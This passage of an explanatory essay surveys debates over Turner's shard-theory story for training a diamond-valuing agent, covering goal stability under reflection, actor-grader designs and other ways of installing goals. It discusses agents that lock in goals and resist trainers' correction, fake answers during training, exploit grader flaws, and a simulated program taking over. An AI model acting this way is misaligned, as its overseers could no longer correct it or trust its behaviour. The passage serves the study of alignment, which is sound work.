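He thought researchers could study the questions about the concept and the shard (2 and 3) early, because both should form long before the agent is superintelligent. Small experiments should also help test whether shard theory is right (1). He cited a study which found that different image-recognition networks learn the same examples in roughly the same order, and that stronger networks go on to learn more. If that holds for agents, the early training of a powerful system should resemble the training of a weaker one. But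 the study looked at classifiers, so it gives little evidence about whether agents acquire motives in a fixed order.

He thought the question of whether the shard survives (4) was harder. Answering it probably requires a better theory of how values form, although researchers might be able to check parts of the answer in existing models. He expected that more thinking, along with answers to the other questions, would settle the one about self-understanding (5).

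In a comment on Nate Soares's *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), Turner said that one of the main ways his story could go wrong was that the diamond shard might not form properly. He saw this as a research question rather than a fatal flaw, and thought relatively simple measures would plausibly solve it, but he considered designing a scoring rule that a superintelligence could not exploit close to hopeless.

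### What Turner has revised since

The copy of the post on Turner's website, TurnTrout, still has the same stages, but his later writing qualifies some of the assumptions behind them. In October 2024 he called shard theory "broadly correct" but wished he had called it a frame rather than a theory. He thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to tell what a chatbot's shards would be. He also wrote that AI had learned language and general concepts instead of developing through robotics and simulated games, as he had imagined between 2018 and 2021.

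A more important revision is to the assumption that the agent is ignorant of its training. In 2022, Turner argued that an early agent would have no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. In a 2025 note added to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he said he had not understood that pretraining a language model would make thoughts about reward possible at the start of reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce" them. The diamond story also begins with a large pretrained model. If the model's training data included text about machine learning, the agent could know about rewards and training before it saw its first contrast case. The updates might then strengthen "do what earns reward" along with "approach diamonds", and Turner could no longer assume that the agent's early behaviour was honest.

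Turner has kept the underlying account of what rewards do. In a later essay, he explained that he had written the original because prominent thinkers seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. Experiments can test whether it does so in practice, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. Turner also mentors a group at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The group's page, *Team Shard*, lists putting shard theory on a "firmer mathematical footing" among its projects.

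## Would a trained interest in diamonds survive growing intelligence and reflection?

In Turner's story, a robot that walks towards diamonds grows into an agent that can study and rewrite itself, and it still wants diamonds at the end. Nate Soares doubted that the early interest would last and published a short criticism of the story in 2022, which Turner answered point by point.

### Learning to think

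Soares thought that training with diamonds alone would produce "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds". Walking up to stones takes little thought, so the training would do little to make the robot smarter. The trainers could set it harder tasks, but the rewards would then also strengthen whatever helped with those tasks, such as an interest in understanding the world or in using memory efficiently. The agent would get smarter, but many of its new goals would have nothing to do with diamonds.

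Turner replied that his curriculum of chess games and mazes already demands thought, and that each task ends at a diamond. He also suggested how the robot might become more capable than the people it first learned to imitate. Simple formulas often predict better than human experts, perhaps because experts notice the right facts but give them the wrong weights. Similarly, the robot could learn useful skills by imitation, and rewards could then improve its choice of when to use each one. He admitted that this would take a lot of training.

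He didn't mind if the agent also came to care about understanding the world, but this is reassuring only if such interests have little influence when the agent starts to revise its own motives.

### Glitter, cut stones and closeness

Soares also expected the robot to pick up proxies. It might come to want glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asked why the robot would want these things instead of diamonds, rather than in addition to them. He accepted that the diamond shard might form badly, but thought this could be fixed.

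His contrast cases address glitter but do less to address closeness, because the robot is always near a diamond when it gets a reward. An agent that only wanted to be near a diamond could carry one around and never make another. The lotteries help a little because they reward the robot for choosing a larger expected number of diamonds. But a robot that liked having many diamonds close by would choose the same way.

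Soares predicted that even an agent with a diamond shard would probably fill the universe with something that wasn't diamond, because the outcome that best satisfies a jumble of proxies is unlikely to be diamond. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't count against such a plan, since the agent could foresee that the plan would produce no diamonds. This is a good reply if the shard is about diamond, but an agent whose shard was about polished, glittering stones wouldn't object to filling the universe with cut glass.

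### Conflicts among motives

Soares's remaining objection was about reflection. Human motives often work only in certain situations. He suggested that people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could remove it by deciding to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or about nearby people as little as distant ones.

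The stronger motive doesn't always win, either. A person may love mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Likewise, an AI's strongest motive in training could be to make diamonds, and it could still give up that motive when it reflects. Soares found almost nothing in Turner's post to rule this out. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at ...”* (2023), he described an early AI as a "giant kludgey mess" that sorts itself out in ways its makers can't predict.

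Turner answered that a motive's strength still matters, since people are more likely to approve, on reflection, of things they often do and greatly enjoy. He also thought the mocking example was a special case, because a person can act on unease about mocking only by giving it up. An interest in diamonds and an interest in making staples compete only for materials and energy, so an agent with both could use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. Turner therefore expected a compromise between the motives, but he called Soares's concern "a live and legit worry" and wanted a mathematical theory of how coalitions of motives form.

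Soares and Yudkowsky repeated the concern in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they mention people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought at about age six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day. Small accidents in an AI's early thinking could matter as much. A companion page, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, warns that an AI might undo any progress towards humane goals "in an afternoon" if it decided it would rather have other goals.

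An AI might begin with curiosity in the form of a blunt urge to explore, then learn to calculate what new information is worth and delete the urge. This could happen to any motive that an agent values only as a means to something else. An agent that wanted diamonds for their own sake would have no such reason to stop wanting them, but one that pursued diamonds only to get rewards might have one.

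### The stability argument

Turner's main reason for expecting the interest in diamonds to last can be set out in four steps:

1. When the agent begins to reflect, it chooses between plans mainly by how many diamonds it expects them to yield.
2. It can predict how a change in its motives would affect its later actions.
3. If it cared less about diamonds, it would make fewer of them.
4. It therefore rejects changes that would make it care less about diamonds.

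Stephen Omohundro made the general form of this argument in 2008. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one of their models, the agent chooses at every step what to do in the world and which utility function to have next. They concluded that letting the agent choose its utility function is harmless if and only if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

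Suppose an agent can make one tonne of diamond a year for ten years. It can also rewrite its goal so that sand counts as diamond, after which it would make no diamond. If it foresees how the rewrite will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function, it compares 10 tonnes with 0 and leaves its goal alone. If it doesn't foresee the change in its behaviour, it expects 10 tonnes either way and has no reason to avoid the rewrite. If it judges each year by the utility function it will have in that year, it rewrites its goal at once, because sand is plentiful and would then count as diamond.

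In symbols, the stable agent maximizes the first of these quantities and the sand-counting agent maximizes the second:

E[Σₜ U₀(sₜ)]  and  E[Σₜ Uₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world in year t, U₀ is the agent's current utility function, and Uₜ is its utility function in year t. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can set its utility to the maximum forever by typing a command instead of a move, and it stops caring about chess.

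Hibbard proved that an agent that judges by its present utility function has at least one best policy that never changes that function. Everitt and colleagues later showed that all of the agent's best policies behave in essentially this way, so it can't make a harmful change by picking among equally good options.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject the general argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. On their view she was never irrational, because by the second day she no longer wanted a blue wall.

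A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly lets the plan fail. That seems right for Turner's agent, which is assumed to choose based on the diamonds it now expects. Southan said in the same discussion that the paper is about what rationality requires and doesn't predict what any agent will do. He also found it plausible that AIs might protect their goals for other reasons. Turner's argument needs only an agent that chooses based on expected diamonds, so it can hold even if Southan and colleagues are right about rationality.

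Soares and Yudkowsky accept this mechanism too. In their example, an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall keeps that goal because it sees that the goal leads to giant cheesecakes. They dispute the first step in Turner's case, that diamonds are still the agent's main motive when it begins to reflect. That step also assumes that the agent's concept of diamond still refers to diamond. If the agent mainly wants glitter, it will by the same reasoning protect its interest in glitter and resist trainers who try to correct it.

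The argument also covers only the changes an agent can foresee. Seth Herd's *The alignment stability problem* (2023) points out that a system that keeps learning may slowly change its understanding of what its goals mean, perhaps over centuries. Herd thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep its values stable if it had a single coherent goal, such as diamond. He was less sure about a system with several goals, which might keep only one of them after reflecting. Turner's agent has several, and the general argument doesn't determine which one it would keep.

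### Which motives govern reflection

One commenter on Soares's post thought that motives tied to planning would have an advantage. An agent first reflects with the machinery it already uses to plan, so an interest in science or power might shape its conclusions more than an interest in diamonds. The commenter wanted ice cream whenever he saw it, but he did not think eating it was valuable in itself, and when making plans he treated the urge as something to work around. A robot that starts out approaching any diamond it sees could come to treat that habit the same way.

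Turner's story partly allows for this. By the time the agent reflects, the diamond shard has long shaped its plans as well as its immediate reactions. But the agent has also learned to seek power, and that motive is active in most situations too.

Suppose, for example, that the agent is choosing between two designs for its successor. One would yield 100 units of diamond and no new knowledge, and the other 20 units of diamond and 100 of knowledge. If the agent gives diamonds 80 percent of the weight and knowledge 20 percent, the designs score 80 and 36, and it picks the one that makes more diamonds. If it gives diamonds only 30 percent and knowledge 70 percent when it reflects, the scores are 30 and 76, and it picks the one that yields more knowledge. Trainers who had watched the agent only in mazes might know the first set of weights and wrongly predict what it would choose when it reflects.

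Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more situation to train for. The trainers could get the agent to think about its own motives and reward it for concluding that it wanted more diamonds. The open question, in his view, was how far training in mazes would carry over to reflection. But an agent that can examine its motives may also understand why the trainers are asking, and it could learn to give the answer they want while keeping its other motives.

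The same difficulty affects a more ambitious proposal from the comments. The trainers would create a million AIs with different reward settings, see which came closest to valuing diamonds, and use the results to design the next batch. They could also repeat this with bananas and chairs, or delete individual shards and see what happened. The commenter worried that the AIs that seemed best might just be "better liars". If so, the experiments would need reliable tools for reading an AI's motives directly.

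The problem was also hard to study in the language models of the time. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) wrote that problems of this kind were not obvious in those models. They proposed that future models might become unstable if they tended to step back and reconsider their priorities and also had unstable preferences. They began to develop tests for both.

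### When the values lock in

Charlie Steiner argued that a training story like Turner's depends on timing that nobody knows how to control. He first titled his post "Shard theory alignment requires magic", using "magic" to mean steps that people don't yet know how to carry out. Turner objected that readers would take this to mean the approach was impossible, and Steiner renamed the post "Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters".

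Steiner used "lock-in" for the point at which an agent starts acting to prevent further rewards from changing its goals. He compared this to a person avoiding heroin because they know how strongly it would stimulate the brain's reward system. An agent that reaches this point too early locks in simple goals that its trainers didn't want, while one that reaches it too late will already have started to exploit flaws in the reward.

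Steiner was writing about human values, but the robot has the same problem. If it began to protect its motives after the first reward, before any contrast cases, it might protect an interest in shiny things. If it learned for too long without protecting them, it might find a way to trigger the reward with no diamond present. Turner admitted in 2025 that a pretrained language model can already have thoughts about reward. This makes the danger of protecting motives too early more serious, because such a model might begin to reflect on its training before it had any diamond shard to protect.

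The difficulty of the tasks also matters. If they are very simple, the agent may learn habits too crude for the intended goal. If they become hard too quickly, it may learn nothing, or learn habits that are better than nothing but still wrong. Steiner gives the example of a beginner who learns chess by playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and is rewarded for every piece captured. The beginner would learn to trade pieces for short-term gains and never learn to win.

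Turner replied that he had raised many of these uncertainties himself. He did not find it obvious that task difficulty had a single suitable range, with bad results on either side. He thought values might form so reliably that most sensible setups would work, even if nobody knew it yet.

Steiner asked how anyone would find out. A process can be robust to some choices but not others, and people who understand it poorly are likely to make some that break it. Turner is right that a method can work before anyone knows it does, but trainers need evidence to decide whether to run it.

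Steiner and Turner both thought that experiments could supply some of this evidence. Steiner suggested using video games and simulated robots to learn how different curricula lead to different behaviour, and Turner had proposed similar work the previous year. But Steiner thought researchers were not ready to study reflection this way. A commenter who was doing such experiments disagreed, and added that he reflected on his own values without locking them in. Steiner replied that what happens in people need not happen by default in trained agents, and that he would be surprised if the experiments could predict when an agent would start protecting its goals.

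### The analogy with human evolution

Both sides also cite humans, whom natural selection shaped to pass on their genes, as evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this shaping failed. People would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, and when they reflect, they judge by their existing values instead of returning to the goal of spreading their genes. An AI trained to make diamonds might depart from its training in the same way.

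A commenter on Soares's post drew the opposite lesson. People have a mixture of drives, such as wanting sex and wanting their children to be safe, rather than a single drive to spread their genes. Contraception and the internet have made it easier to satisfy some of these drives without having children, but most people still have children. If a mixture of proxies can survive that much change, an interest in diamonds might too.

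Another commenter replied that as education and income rise, people tend to have fewer children and often choose pets or other spending instead. A population that stays below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman shrinks towards zero. At a steady 1.4, each generation would be two thirds the size of the last, and fewer than 2 percent of the original number would remain after ten generations. The first commenter answered that people differ widely from the average, and that some choose to have many children even with contraception and education available, as if they valued children for their own sake. He took this as evidence against the near-certain, total failure that he believed MIRI expected. The other commenter said he had not been defending that prediction, but still saw a substantial chance that people would eventually stop having children.

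The reason birth rates fell is also unclear. *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition*, from the Institute for Family Studies, lists contraception, lower child mortality, less need for children's work on farms, women's education and more entertainment as possible causes, and notes that most of these explanations have critics. An economist at Econlib doubts that contraception was decisive, because American soldiers came home from the Second World War familiar with condoms and still produced a baby boom. *The quantum effect of fertility* (Vistesen, 2022) describes the idea that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each one, because success in a modern economy is expensive. If that is the main cause, smaller families may reflect a change in how parents pursue success for their children rather than a loss of interest in children.

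None of these people could rewrite their own brains, so birth rates are weak evidence of how an agent would resolve its conflicts once it could edit itself. But they do show that when circumstances change, a motive can diverge from the goal that training selected for.

How much this counts against Turner depends on whether diamonds are more like genes or children in the comparison. Natural selection favoured copies of genes, but our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they could not have learned to want copies of their genes. They did have a concept of children, and many people still want children. Turner assumes that his robot starts with a concept of diamond, which would make diamonds more like children. If so, the human case suggests that the robot's interest in diamonds could last, but that the robot might pursue it less as its other interests became easier to satisfy.

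## Is wanting diamonds different from wanting plans rated high in diamonds?

Turner wanted training to give the robot its own interest in diamonds. A designer could instead split the system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts what each plan would lead to and scores it by the predicted number of diamonds. The designer would have to build a good enough grader and train the actor to find plans with high scores. Late in 2022 Turner argued, partly in joint work with Garrett Baker, that this design would fail even if the actor's training went perfectly.

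### The actor and the grader

An actor that cares only about scores has no reason to prefer plans whose scores are accurate. Any grader that people could build will overrate some plans, and some of those will score higher than the best plan for really making diamonds. The better the actor gets at finding high scores, the more likely it is to find the grader's mistakes. Turner concluded that successful training would make the actor pursue high ratings for diamond production. The actor would make diamonds only as long as that was the best way to get a high rating.

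He compares this to a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the boy studies either way. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that keeps her son near the gym. If he cares about her ratings, he starts spending time there. If he also became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A boy who cared about working hard could also discover this flaw in her ratings, but he would have no reason to exploit it.

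The agent in this argument doesn't tamper with the grader, whereas the agent that wanted pictures of diamonds had to take over its webcam. The grader doesn't even have to exist. For example, a plan's rating could be whatever Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while.

Turner doubted that a better grader would solve the problem. He considered a procedure in which enhanced humans think about each plan for 5,000 years before scoring it, and expected that some possible plans would impair the judges' thinking and lead them to give a huge score. A commenter said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would then refuse to score any plan he couldn't safely read. Turner replied that the actor would still defeat the procedure unless it handled every possible plan correctly. But refusing probably helps more than he allowed, since such a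 grader fails only on plans that look safe to read but aren't. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

He accepted one exception. A grader can't be fooled if it gives a score of 1 to a single plan, written out in advance, and 0 to everything else. But its designers must already know the plan they want, and they would be using a superintelligent actor because they don't know the best way to make diamonds.

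Turner also noticed that simpler goals don't seem to make grading easier. He expected a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe in the real world, just as it would one for diamonds. If he is right, some of the difficulty of the diamond maximizer comes from this design.

### Picking the best of many scores

Even a grader with no systematic bias will tend to overrate the winning plan, because the highest score is likely to include a large positive error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces a 2006 example by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

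The overestimate grows as the number of options rises. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for errors that follow a bell curve. The largest of n errors is, on average, about

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above zero, for any n from 2 to 100 million.

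This example is not Turner's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose every plan would yield 1,000 tonnes of diamond, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes.

| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 tonnes |
| 100 | 25 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 49 tonnes |

The largest search covers more than 300,000 times as many plans as the smallest, but its overestimate is less than six times as large. The overestimate also does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good.

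Now suppose the plans' true yields differ, with a standard deviation of 30 tonnes. The best-scoring of three plans will yield about 24 tonnes more than an average plan, and the best-scoring of a million about 139 tonnes more. The grader overrates the best-scoring of the million by about 15 tonnes, but that plan still yields far more diamond than the best-scoring of three. Small random errors are therefore a weak reason to avoid searching widely.

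Rare large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 would yield no diamond at all, but the grader gives it a score of 2,000 tonnes. An actor that considers three plans has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers a million has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. Since 2,000 tonnes is higher than the score of any plan that would produce diamond, the wider search almost always ends with no diamond. A score of 2 billion tonnes would do no more damage, because the bad plan already ranks first at 2,000.

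These figures assume that the actor comes up with plans at random. An actor that understood the grader could work out the grader's flaws and make plans that exploit them, so it would hardly matter how rare the flaws were.

### Rewards, scores and motives

Turner's criticism applies only to agents that want high scores. Wanting high scores is easy to confuse with getting rewards in training or using scores to make a choice.

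Trainers who reward a robot for touching diamonds are scoring its behaviour, but according to Turner, the robot need not come to care about rewards. One commenter mentioned an agent that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Nobody had to define a backflip, and the feedback could have produced an agent that does backflips without tracking what people think of its performance.

People also use scores to choose without wanting the scores themselves. Turner might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds the most fun. He wants a fun day. His goal would be different if he only wanted to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

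He gives two examples of a man called Bill. In the first, Bill finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone, and he judges each idea, such as calling the police, by whether it would help get them back. Bill resembles the actor only in the second example, where he lies on his bed and wants just to believe that he has diamonds. He studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself.

Let W(p) be the future that an agent predicts if it follows plan p, D(W(p)) the amount of diamond in that future, and G(p) the score the agent expects from the grader. An agent that wants diamonds compares plans by D(W(p)), and one that wants high scores compares them by G(p). Suppose plan p produces no diamonds but exploits a software fault that makes the grader print 10 million. Then D(W(p)) is 0 and G(p) is 10 million. Both agents understand what the plan does, but only the agent that wants high scores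 carries it out.

Turner sketched a program for an agent that wants diamonds. The program generates five changes to its current plan, predicts their results, and keeps the first change that raises the expected number of diamonds. Turner's main critic in the comments objected that this program also searches for high outputs from an evaluator, and asked for a definition that would exclude this program but include the actor. Turner tried several and admitted that none was good enough.

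Writing this in symbols answers part of the objection. Turner's program does search for high values of D(W(p)), so it can choose a bad plan because its prediction or its concept of diamond is wrong. But a plan to corrupt its own evaluator gets a low value, because the agent predicts that the plan will produce few diamonds. The critic is right that an actor would also reject such plans if the grader gave them low scores, but the grader would have to recognize all of them, including any that the actor devised to get past it.

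### Impure diamonds

The same critic argued that an agent that really valued diamonds would run into a similar problem. He imagined an AI with fleets of diamond factories that finds a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale, even a 0.001 percent improvement is enormous, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Its search for efficiency would keep producing doubtful cases, and it would have to spend effort refining its concept of diamond. The critic asked how this differs from an actor putting pressure on a grader.

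Yudkowsky's definition would let the AI calculate how much the impurities would lower its score, as with carbon-13, and weigh that loss against the energy it saved. Turner's agent has only a learned concept of diamond, which might not determine whether the trade is worthwhile.

A commenter who sided with Turner replied that an AI that wanted diamonds would try not to fool itself. It could look for savings that raised no doubts about what counts as diamond. Or it could accept 99.9 percent purity, but only after finding a way to stop itself from lowering the threshold again. He guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would accept about as much impurity as its original concept of diamond allowed. An actor has the opposite incentive, because it gains whenever the grader resolves a doubtful case in its favour.

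This answer shows why the agent would protect its own concept of diamond, but that concept might not match what people mean by the word. Another commenter argued that the conflict therefore remains. If the AI's concept differed from its programmers', they would think it had found a loophole, while the AI would think it had found a clever way to make diamonds. According to the main critic, trainers could cause such a mismatch by rewarding the robot for a picture of a diamond that they mistook for a real one. They might also reward it for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks", and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

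Turner replied that having the wrong value is a different fault from looking for a grader's errors. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that he would overrate. Turner is right about the child's motive, but an AI that values quartz by mistake and fills the universe with it produces no more diamond than an actor that fools its grader.

The two also disagreed about how much the trainers would have to get right. The critic argued that trainers can't give an AI the right interest without accurately judging what it does and why, and that anyone who could do that could also build a reliable grader. Turner answered that trainers have to judge only the situations that actually come up, and only until the AI can protect its interest in diamonds itself, whereas a grader has to withstand every plan that a much smarter actor might propose.

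Turner's requirement looks easier to meet. His trainers could examine every stone by hand during the early trials, before the robot was clever enough to deceive them. But they would be relying on an early interest in diamonds to survive as the AI became more intelligent, and Soares doubted that it would. The critic raised a similar worry, comparing such an AI to people who gained the ability to edit their own brains. He expected several of these people to destroy themselves through carelessness.

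The critic also saw an advantage in graders. People who don't yet know what they want could build a grader that favours plans to help them find out. This advantage matters for human values but helps little with diamonds, because the designers have already chosen the goal.

### How widely the agent searches

Whether an agent that wants diamonds gets fooled also depends on how it looks for plans. Turner wrote that he usually considers at most three plans, and that the outcome depends mostly on which plans come to mind. One commenter compared two ways of getting a language model to write an essay praising a company. If the model writes the essay word by word, as usual, the result will probably be reasonable. If a program instead searches for the text of that length to which the same model assigns the highest probability, he expected it to find something like the word "good" repeated hundreds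 of times.

Another commenter suggested that the two methods are related. Suppose an agent's chance of choosing a plan is proportional to

P(p) · e^(S(p)/T)

where P(p) is how often the plan would normally come to mind, S(p) is its score, and T sets how cautious the agent is. This is equivalent to maximizing the expected score minus a penalty for straying from the agent's usual plans. (The penalty is T times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models.) As T gets smaller, the agent comes closer to simply taking the plan with the highest score.

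In the invented example, one plan in 100,000 was worthless but scored 2,000 tonnes, while honest plans scored about 1,000. With T set to 200 tonnes, the agent would choose a worthless plan only about 0.15 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent with T at 50. But if the honest plans differ as before, an agent with T at 200 gains only about 4.5 tonnes over an average plan, while the best-scoring of a million honest plans gains 139. A third commenter made the general point that methods like this let designers trade capability for safety without solving the underlying problem.

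Turner relied more on reflection. An agent that can think about its own thinking can predict what would happen if it examined every possible plan and took the one with the highest score. If it predicts that it would probably end up with a worthless plan and few diamonds, it has a reason to search some other way. An actor that wants high scores has no such reason, because a plan that fools the grader still gets a high score.

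But an agent can avoid only the mistakes it foresees. Turner agreed that a boy who valued hard work might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent, and die. Another critic pointed out that people often fall for cults and crazy ideologies, some of which they invent themselves, even though they consider few plans. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner replied that other people usually design such ideas to win followers, but he conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

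An agent with several interests could also deceive itself. In Turner's example, a person's taste for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would help the economy, which appeals to their wish to help others. In his diamond story, an interest in power could similarly lead the agent to see plans that serve that interest as good for diamond production. Turner expected this to stop once the agent's interests had reached a bargain, but until then one part of the agent would be an actor and another its grader.

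Turner's distinction between the two motives holds despite these objections, because an agent that wants diamonds and one that wants high scores will choose differently whenever both know of a flaw in the grader. Whether wanting diamonds also keeps an agent from being fooled, as he claims, depends on how the agent generates plans and how well it can predict its own mistakes. Turner suspected that Yudkowsky's simplification, which makes the diamond maximizer unreflective, might make the problem unsolvable, because the agent could no longer notice that a search would mislead it. This is a danger only if the agent's measure of diamond has errors. In a universe of classical atoms, AIXI-atomic's counting code would have none, so it could safely search every plan.

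## Could the goal be installed by some other route?

AIXI-atomic could count diamond without error in a universe of classical atoms because people wrote its physics by hand. In 2022, an applicant to a MATS project led by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar proposed a similar approach for the real universe. Physicists would write a simulation of the universe, and a computer with unlimited power would use it to test every design for a diamond-making machine. People would then build the machine whose simulated future contained the most diamond.

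### Testing every possible machine

The physicists would use the approximate laws that already work for molecules, electricity and gravity, so they would not need a final theory of matter. To pick out our universe from all the others that obey the same laws, they would enter rough facts, such as that between five and ten billion humans live at certain coordinates, along with exact readings from sensors spread across the Earth. The computer would simulate every starting state that roughly resembled the early universe and discard any whose history contradicted this data. If several similar histories survived, it would average their amounts of diamond. If none did, the physicists would look for a faulty sensor or a mistake in their physics and try again.

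The team would know the format of the simulation, so it could write the diamond-counting function D by hand. A simulation that modeled nothing smaller than molecules might not show how carbon atoms were bonded. The applicant suggested switching to an atomic model wherever there was a lot of carbon, or recognizing diamond by its large-scale properties.

The candidate machines are all the possible contents of a supercomputer's memory. Even a 1,000-bit memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents. For each one, the simulation would place a supercomputer with that memory in the world and add up the diamond that resulted. But the computer running the search is also part of the universe, so a faithful simulation would have to include the computer simulating itself, and so on without end. To avoid this, the applicant would seal both computers in a box and have the simulation treat the inside as nearly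 empty until the box opened.

The search selects a machine by its results, so nobody has to give the machine a goal or find a concept inside it. The applicant expected the winner to be an intelligent agent. A machine smaller than the Earth can't store the position of every useful molecule in the universe, so it could score highly only by having a general method for making diamond. The computer would also test each machine in slightly altered universes, to mark down any that depended on luck. The winner might still be something stranger, such as a pattern that makes anyone who sees it care only about diamonds.

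The applicant was most worried about intelligent beings inside the simulations. While the computer is testing machines, only a number comes out of each simulation, so these beings can influence the choice only by raising their universe's diamond score. This is harmless if the score is right, but if it is even slightly wrong about what counts as diamond, such a large search strongly favors machines that exploit the error. The earlier step of picking out our universe is more dangerous, because the physicists look at much more than a number. The applicant imagined a universe whose stars spell out a threat telling the physicists to stop.

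One suggested remedy is to end the search as soon as it finds a machine that scores 80 percent of the physically possible amount of diamond. Nobody knows how many machines would reach this score by making diamond and how many by exploiting an error. If the ratio were a thousand to one, a search in random order that stopped at the first success would find a real diamond maker about 99.9 percent of the time. A complete search would pick the machine with the highest score, even if that score came from exploiting an error.

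The physics would also stay fixed once the search for a machine began. A machine that used an undiscovered law to pack carbon more tightly would fail in the simulation, and the computer would reject it. The applicant expected the winning machine to ignore possible deals with agents it could never interact with, since the simulation tracks only physical causes and effects.

The applicant gave the general idea about a 30 percent chance of working if there were no other important problems, and no more than 15 percent allowing for problems not yet noticed. These estimates depend on treating the computer mostly as an ideal device outside the world, but Yudkowsky specified a very large physical one. On physical hardware, simulated beings would have many more ways to interfere, and the applicant thought the first big search would probably end with one of the programs taking over. The proposal therefore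 comes closer to solving the unreflective version of the problem than the full one. The applicant also acknowledged that it could not be used at all with any attainable amount of computing power.

### Setting the value of a concept

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn as the human brain does, suggested a much easier method in 2023. An AI would learn its own world model, and its developers would then find a concept in that model and directly edit how much the AI values it.

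His example is a person who comes to love the moon. Suppose the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and this makes a huge impression on you. You start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed cards and thinking about becoming an astronaut. If a villain planned to blow up the moon, you would want to stop them. You would come to care about the moon in this way without anyone defining it for you or telling you what to do about it.

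Byrnes explains this by dividing the brain's work in two. One part, roughly the cortex, produces thoughts, including plans. Another, roughly the basal ganglia, gives each thought a value, which is high if the thought is appealing. As a simple model, he supposes that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of concept i and wᵢ is how much of the thought it makes up. Take the thought of hanging a picture of the moon on the wall, and suppose that half of it is "moon", 30 percent is "poster on the wall" and 20 percent is "white circle". If these concepts have values of 0, 1 and 0, the thought has a value of 0.3. If the value of "moon" then rises to 10, the value of the thought rises to 5.3. The thought of going to the moon becomes more appealing for the same reason.

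The formula alone would also make the thought of destroying the moon appealing, because that thought includes the moon. Byrnes thinks the brain reverses the sign of the value because the moon is present at the start of the thought and absent at the end. A diamond maximizer would need a similar rule, or it might assign a positive value to the thought of losing its diamonds.

Byrnes wrote about an AI that values human flourishing, but diamond would suit his method better. He wanted a single concept tied to recognizable situations, because an AI could compare possible futures with it more easily than with a long philosophical definition. To find the concept, engineers could show the AI videos and record which parts of its network became active when someone said "diamond." Those parts might instead represent a person saying the word, so Byrnes would examine when they were active and what they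 connected to. He also thought the AI would have to learn to distinguish the real world from videos, which might require training it in a robot body.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, rewards have to link the diamond concept to the agent's decisions. Byrnes's engineers make that link themselves, so they don't need contrast cases to weaken an interest in shininess. But they need to find the right concept, and the available methods are incomplete. They also need to make the edit after the AI has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

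The simplest edit would give "diamond" a very high value and everything else a value of zero. A perfect planner would still recharge its battery, because it would see that this led to more diamonds. Byrnes doubted that a real agent could work out every useful step this way. So he would let the AI's learning process pass some of the value of diamonds on to useful steps, such as recharging. The AI might then come to care about these steps for their own sake and, on reflection, might choose them over diamonds. He expected each step to receive less value than the goal it served, and hoped this would keep the diamond goal dominant.

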